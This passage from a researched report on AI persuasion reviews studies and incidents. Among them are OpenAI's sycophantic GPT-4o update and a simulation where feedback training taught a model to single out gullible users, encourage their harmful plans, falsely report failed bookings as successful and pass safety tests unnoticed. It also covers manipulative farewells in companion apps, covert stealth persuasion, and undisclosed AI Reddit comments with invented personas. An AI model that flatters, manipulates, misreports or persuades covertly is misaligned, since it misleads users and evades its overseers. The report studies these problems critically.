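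People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent each day, but this happened at the same rate in all three groups, so being remembered made no detectable difference to attachment or to this aspect of trust. To test reliance, the researchers asked participants to think of unusual uses for a household object with an AI that made some impossible suggestions. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of these. The group whose chatbot remembered them accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, and accepting a sensible suggestion isn't over-reliance.

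On the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That can't fully explain the result for the version with memory, which had not yet stored anything about the user. Its instructions for personalising replies may also have made its advice less appealing. The gap narrowed considerably over the five days.

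Memory may have led people to disclose more about themselves. The number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster in the group with memory than in the group without it, although participants did not report deeper or more intimate conversations. This result was also exploratory. If later studies confirm it, a chatbot that remembers its users would learn about them faster, and users might not notice that they were telling it more.

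The chatbot in this study gave advice and had no assigned position to promote, so the results provide little evidence about persuasion. Five days is also short compared with the months of conversations some users have stored. Akbulut and colleagues note that richer sources, such as emails and calendars, might have different effects.

None of these trials tested the strongest version of the claim, that a chatbot becomes substantially more persuasive when it has a long, detailed and accurate memory of someone who uses it willingly. This is plausible because such a chatbot could know which arguments its user had already rejected, whose opinion they respected and what they had regretted buying. But much of that might come up in conversation anyway, and if users are persuaded mainly by facts about the subject, knowing their history may add little.

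A direct test would recruit people who had used a chatbot with memory for months. It would randomly switch the memory on or off for a conversation in which the chatbot argued for an assigned position. Both groups would then be equally familiar with the chatbot, and only its knowledge of them would differ. ChatGPT already offers chats without personalisation, so the switch should not be difficult. The researchers would also need to check the stored information with each participant, because many mistakes in it could hide the effect of accurate information.

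## Commercial incentives: training on users' approval and advertising in chats

In most of the trials described so far, researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. In a commercial product, persuasive behaviour can also develop without anyone asking for it, because the company rewards the model for pleasing users. The company can also sell advertisers access to users' conversations and attention.

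### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

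The problem arose in post-training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

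Suppose a user plans to spend her savings on opening a café. An honest reply points out that she hasn't budgeted for quiet months, and a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the combined score, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.62. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training then favours flattery although nobody chose to reward it.

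These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights. But the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI says the update also included changes involving memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen information remembered from earlier chats make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

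Before the release, OpenAI ran its prepared tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, since one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had probably helped to cause it.

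By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users went well.

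*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users suspected a deliberate business decision to keep people talking, while others blamed the training process. OpenAI's accounts support the second explanation, although a company has an obvious reason to describe such an episode as a mistake. The two explanations also overlap, because OpenAI could have produced a flattering model without wanting one, by treating users' immediate approval as a sign of a better product.

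### Learning which users to manipulate

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2021 that customer feedback would train models to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, released five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show how manipulative such training could make models.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a positive or negative rating. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with the most positive and most negative ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. The conversations were therapy-like chats, trip bookings, requests for advice on whether to do something harmful,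 and discussions of political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like chats, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and the model learned to give it. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed and users reacted badly when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

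Not every user would reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only a small share of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this from other cues when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

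A simple calculation shows why training leads to this result. Suppose that 98% of users prefer sound advice and 2% prefer encouragement of their harmful plans. Suppose also that users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time to the kind of reply they prefer and 10% of the time to the other kind. A model that gives everyone sound advice has an approval rate of 88.4%, while one that encourages everyone's harmful plans has a rate of 11.6%. A model that gives each group what it prefers has a rate of 90%. This is only 1.6 percentage points higher than the rate for giving everyone sound advice, but reinforcement learning still pushes the model towards the higher score.

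Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see, on average, only two with a gameable user. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training data into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking conversations, however, the model trained after this filtering stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

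The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation even if only a few users reward it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. But the researchers simulated all the users and wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people are gameable or how much harm such a model would do them.

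*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Even brief conversations with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted the sycophantic model more, which gives companies little commercial reason to remove the sycophancy.

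*Position* (2026), an article arguing for models that serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, because models don't learn to distinguish emotional support from agreement. It cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming people whose beliefs were increasingly detached from reality. Agreeable replies could also draw out more sensitive details, which the system could then use to steer the person. Li and colleagues describe this sequence as a possibility to test, since existing studies haven't established all of it.

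### Persuasion techniques in everyday answers

A model may also use persuasive language when a user only wants information. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions people had asked on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and things they wanted explained. The researchers told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in others. Another language model then checked the replies for 40 persuasion techniques.

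Of 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade, all but three contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common were logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, and framing, or presenting information in a particular light, which appeared in 34.3%. The list of techniques also includes encouragement and prompting people to reflect, so it's hard to see how anyone could give useful advice without using at least one of them.

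Of the popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a technique. Length may explain part of the gap, since longer replies have room for more techniques. People more often appealed to negative emotions or cited personal experience, while models relied more on logic and evidence. In conversations about mental health, the models used encouragement in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues consider this shift arguably appropriate but warn that it could validate harmful beliefs.

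When told to persuade, the models invited users to reflect in only 3.7% of replies, 17.6 percentage points less than without the instruction, and used framing much more often. Their everyday answers thus left users more room to think for themselves. The audit counted techniques in simulated conversations and did not measure whether those techniques changed anyone's mind.

### When a user says goodbye

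Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, mostly earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what the chatbots do when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of real conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

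The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and said goodbye. They collected 200 responses per app and classed a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye. Manipulative responses made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

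De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%. It is unclear from either figure whether the companies intended this behaviour. It could result from training on engagement or from a model imitating clingy characters in fiction.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

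| Response to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
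| Claim to exist solely for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Manipulative farewells reportedly increased engagement "by up to 14×", but that figure is for the number of messages after the hint, which rose from a very low starting point. Time increased about sixfold, or by 82 seconds, and the extra messages averaged only about five words. Participants were also paid and said goodbye because they were told to, so many may not have been in a hurry to leave.

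The hint worked by making people curious, and anger led people to send more messages in response to the manipulative farewells, but enjoyment didn't keep them in the conversation. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

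The hint produced the most extra engagement of any tactic, but it didn't make people more inclined to stop using the app, complain about it or hold the company liable. Market pressure might therefore discourage threats and guilt trips but not the hint, which is more effective.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT and targeting from Meta AI

Advertising gives companies another reason to keep people talking, and a way to make money from what they say. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI reported that by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 21 October, according to the company, they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

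The advertisements appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI chooses them by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Users can switch off personalisation or the use of past chats and memory, and can delete their advertising data.

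OpenAI excludes sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics from advertising. At the launch, it also promised not to show advertisements in the accounts of people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. That promise applied to accounts, but by May American advertisers could also reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

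Users in the European Union have more choice over their data. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, explains that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for personalised advertisements, which draw on past chats, but not for generic ones, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. The policy also lists a free version without advertisements but with additional restrictions. The distinction between the two kinds of advertisement may explain why Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that OpenAI does not use past chats or memories, a description that fits only generic advertisements.

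Advertisers can also use their own data to target users. In October 2026, the news site 404 Media bought advertisements in ChatGPT to see how targeting worked. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that a list needs at least 25,000 matches before it can be used for targeting. The minimum makes it difficult to single out one person. But when someone clicks through to an advertiser's website from an ad targeted at a particular subject, the advertiser can guess what they were discussing.

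In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram in most countries. A chat about hiking, for example, could lead to advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target advertisements, and it referred users to their existing advertising preferences.

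In April 2026, OpenAI began letting advertisers pay per click. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, argues that this will put pressure on the product, because advertisers can now compare their results with those from Google or Meta. If ChatGPT's results are worse, Battelle expects OpenAI to change it until they improve. This forecast is based on how earlier internet companies developed, and none of OpenAI's statements suggests that advertising has affected ChatGPT's answers.

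### Steering a purchase

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what could happen if advertising did affect the answers. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

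The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
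| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A chatbot that simply listed sponsored books first did not clearly lead more people to choose one than the search engine did. The share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. With the labels and the warning, that share was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intention made its persuasion less effective but harder to notice.

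Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. The low accuracy in the labelled version is harder to interpret, but Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the labels but not considered labelled promotion to be bias.

The stakes were low. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and between 61% and 70% did so, depending on the version. Many evidently had no strong preference for their book, which would have made them easy to steer. A chatbot may have much less influence over someone who is choosing a car or already has a favourite brand. The researchers selected the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, and steering people towards them did not necessarily leave anyone with a worse book.

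The experiment tested advertising that was not separated from the model's answers, so its results don't show that the advertisements now in ChatGPT have such an effect. OpenAI labels those advertisements, displays them separately from the answers and says they do not influence what the model writes. The results do suggest that a label alone would not be an adequate substitute for that separation.

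People who dislike the advertisements can pay for a more expensive plan or, in the United States, stay on the free plan without them and accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI also argues that it has a strong interest in keeping users' trust, which it calls its "North Star". In March 2026, it reported that few users dismissed the advertisements and that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust. In August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong.

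The fear of losing users' trust restrains a company if users can tell when it has abused that trust. In the book experiment, however, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine, even when the chatbot was steering them. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who wanted to keep their book fell by only about five percentage points in the versions with a persuasive chatbot.

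## Persuasion in ordinary use: eight weeks of stealth, a Reddit trial and campaign texts

A company that controls a chatbot could use it to promote political views as well as products. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss claims so out of place. A more careful company might have its chatbot raise a view only where it fitted the conversation.

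Nearly all experiments before *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) had paid people to have a persuasive conversation, usually a single one with an unfamiliar chatbot. In ordinary use, people may never have such a conversation, but a familiar assistant could repeat its arguments for weeks. The paper tested how well such repetition would persuade them.

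### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up for a purpose-built chatbot with features such as web search and voice conversations. Participants who already used another AI could bring a description of their preferences written by that AI. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the chatbot and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.

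The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. The stealth group of 1,422 people used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other 632 used the ordinary assistant and then had one overtly persuasive conversation about the policy as part of the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

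Basic income was meant to be an easy topic for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and questions about jobs or money give an assistant natural openings to raise it. The assistant's instructions were to add one or two sentences on the policy, at most once per conversation, and to leave it out if no opening arose. A bookkeeper who asked whether software might replace her could get a useful answer that also mentioned how a guaranteed income would help people in her position.

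Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the policy at least once. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised exposure to 60% by the end, which would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

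| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude shift (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on whether to support $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming the policy (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

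### From assignment to exposure

The 0.034 figure is an average across everyone assigned to the stealth assistant, including the 40% who never saw it mention basic income. Leaving those people out would undermine the comparison, because the researchers randomised which assistant people got, not whether they talked to it about taxes or unemployment.

If the unexposed people did not change their views at all, the whole average shift came from the exposed 60% of the group. That gives a rough estimate of 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, per exposed person. This assumes that the hidden instructions affected opinions only through conversations that mentioned the policy. That would be false if, for example, the instructions also influenced the assistant's answers about poverty without leading it to name basic income. Some of the shift would then have come from people counted as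 unexposed, and 0.057 would be too high.

Velez and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068, because they counted only conversations in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side, which excluded some hedged mentions. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divided by 0.51 instead of 0.60.

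Both estimates are less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The number of exposures didn't seem to matter much. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's. A passing remark may be too brief to persuade many people.

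Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because its effect was measured within minutes, while some of the stealth arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the overt shift of 0.36 faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did in the 19-model experiment, it would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.15 within a month, still about twice the stealth effect per exposed person. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

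A smaller test during the first four weeks suggests that secrecy itself was not the obstacle. Participants received an incentive to discuss social media with the assistant. It had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey it was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this test, but it suggests that an assistant with a hidden aim can persuade people reasonably well when they are already discussing the subject.

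### What users noticed, and what the trial left out

Compared with the control group, people with the stealth assistant were slightly more likely to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company attempting covert persuasion could lose users.

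That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Being paid to have ten conversations a week may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving, so the trial can't show what they would have done if they had been free to choose their chatbot.

Some features of the trial, especially the choice of topic and the suggestions to discuss economics, probably made persuasion easier than usual. But it was made harder by the fact that participants had used the assistant for only a month and knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information. The researchers also kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive or make them rely on biased sources. A company might use stronger instructions, take either of those other steps, or tilt its answers on many subjects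 at once, although Velez and colleagues point out that broader bias would give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

The confidence interval for the stealth effect on support for $1,500 a month runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one that would decide a close referendum.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

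An earlier field trial reported much more success on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, even partly. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling its members. They described the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

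For each new post, their system randomly chose one of three methods. The generic method used only the post. The personalised method also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third method used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. Comments usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post.

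The personalised comments won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the specially trained ones 9%, compared with 3% for comments by people. The personalised version outperformed 99% of the forum's regular commenters. But it beat the generic version by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, so the profiles added little or no detectable benefit.

The comparison with people is less reliable than these figures suggest. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, excluding those posts would have raised the success rate. It is unclear from the abstract whether the figure for human comments also excludes deleted posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783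 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7%. That is well below the rates for the two best versions, presumably because the total includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts.

People also award deltas publicly and may do so partly out of politeness or sympathy, which matters because the accounts invented personal histories. The forum's moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that one account claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the instructions barred the model from lying about facts but allowed it to make up a persona.

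Readers can't check a stranger's account of being assaulted the way they can check a crime statistic. Comments that relied on invented accounts like this were deceptive, even if everything else in them was true. The abstract doesn't give separate results for comments without an invented identity, so the trial can't show how well honest AI comments would have done.

The moderators objected that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part and that its rules banned undisclosed AI. They also said the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Velez and colleagues later showed that a covert trial can obtain consent by warning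 people that they might encounter persuasive information, but not telling them the subject.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but it called the project's risks minimal and considered suppressing the results disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The researchers then abandoned the study, The Decoder reported.

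The Zurich accounts hid that they were run by AI, but their aim was clear because replies on r/ChangeMyView are supposed to challenge the original post. The stealth assistant was openly an AI but hid its aim. It also had to wait for a suitable moment to persuade, whereas the Reddit users had already set aside time to read objections to their views.

### Chatbots in campaign texts

Campaigns rarely find voters in that frame of mind. In 2026, some American campaigns used chatbots to text back and forth with voters before the midterm elections. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia whose campaign did this, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but saw the texts as another way to make voters feel heard.

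When campaigns use AI to text voters, a person usually writes the first message and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies, according to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, which sells these chatbots, advises campaigns to open with a short introduction and a question. Its co-founder told Deseret News (2026) that its chatbots draw on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, and that voters can text the number again at any time. Campaigns also record what voters say they care about and use it to shape later messages.

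Few voters reply. Tadepalli, citing the CBS News report, writes that one campaign got a response from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. In a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, the group Defend Our Courts sent chatbot texts to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.

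Vector Political, another company in the business, gave Javaid a higher response rate of 5% to 10%. But it also said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 100 texts. These claims could both be true if each voter received about four to twelve texts on average. Anyone comparing response rates therefore needs to know whether they are per text or per person.

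Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, starting 17,000 conversations. Even if each conversation worked as well as the overt one about basic income, changing the choice of 21 people in 100, the campaign would gain about 3,600 votes, or 0.36% of the people it texted. Voters' preferences between candidates are usually harder to change than their views on basic income. If the chatbot persuaded three people in 100, the campaign would gain 510 votes.

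Low response rates also limit how much money AI can save. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, including Kalla from the stealth trial, estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. In practice, a saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but hardly transforms its budget, though Simon, who cites the estimate, says AI makes persuasion "dirt cheap" in theory.

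If contacting a voter costs *c*, a share *r* of voters reply and a share *p* of those are persuaded, the cost per persuaded voter is *c*/(*rp*), ignoring the small cost of running the model. With an invented cost of 3 cents per voter, a 1.7% response rate and a 3% success rate, this is about $59. If the response rate falls to 0.9%, the cost rises to $111, and the AI loses its advantage over traditional methods even though it is just as persuasive.

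Overuse could push response rates down further. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns abused it, and that rescuing channels people already hate is not the best use of AI. One Ohio voter described getting up to five political texts a day. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports only a modest effect even on whether people vote, which is usually easier to influence than whom they vote for.

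In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative said that AI agents that call voters to persuade them were "on the horizon". A call might hold a voter's attention better than a text, but only if the voter answers.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Tadepalli shares Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Participants in experiments have already agreed to listen, while a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. If this is right, a more persuasive model would make little difference in politics unless it could also get people to listen.

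The stealth trial supports much of this argument, but it also shows that reaching people is not enough. Most of the stealth group saw the assistant's message, and it barely persuaded them. The scarce resource seems to be sustained attention to the subject, like the attention people gave the overt conversation and the discussion of social media.

Tadepalli also relies on the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. He argues that effective AI persuasion should instead have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed.

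This is weak evidence about chatbots. An AI-generated advertisement is a static message, so we can infer little about conversation from its failure. Democrats used chatbots too, including in West Virginia and Wisconsin. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Above all, polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as misjudging who will vote, and a four-point error would hide any effect as small as the 0.36% in the generous calculation above. The results make an enormous effect unlikely, but we can't use them to tell a small effect from none.

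A campaign could measure the effect of chatbot texts by choosing at random which voters receive them, then surveying everyone on its list, including those who never reply to the texts. This would estimate the effect on the whole list, as Velez and colleagues did for their stealth group, rather than just on the small and probably unusual group who reply.

Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models described five, none of which rated above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to detect. Schneier writes in *AI and the Future of American Politics* that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later.

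It is unclear how easily people would notice covert persuasion. The Zurich researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that the researchers' comments might be AI-generated, but according to the CMV Mod Team, Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could catch a biased assistant by regularly sending it the same questions, because covert persuasion has to appear in its replies. That should work if the assistant's instructions apply to every user, but less well if it singles out a few susceptible users, as models learned to do in the simulations of training on user feedback. None of this is evidence that successful hidden campaigns exist, but they could exist without having been detected.

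### Voters who ask for advice

The attention argument is weakest where people go to a chatbot for advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (October 2026) described voters who used AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), voters at the door used to ask campaign workers about things that had gone viral on social media, and now tell them what ChatGPT says.

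Such requests are still a tiny share of what people use chatbots for. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, every 100 million conversations would include about 10,000 such requests, and the rate may well have risen as election day approached.

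These voters are probably not typical. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged, and therefore harder to persuade. Someone who asks which of two unfamiliar candidates for county judge to choose seems less likely to fit that description. Such a person may have no opinion to defend, and the chatbot already has their attention.

A chatbot can influence these voters without being told to persuade them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a study in which chatbots presented the Republican case on the economy more coherently than the Democratic one. The study attributes such differences to how consistently a party frames an issue across its own material, official records and the news. A party could therefore improve what chatbots tell voters by publishing more consistent material, without texting anyone.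 WTOP adds that chatbots cite local news more often than national news, and can answer the same question differently in different languages.

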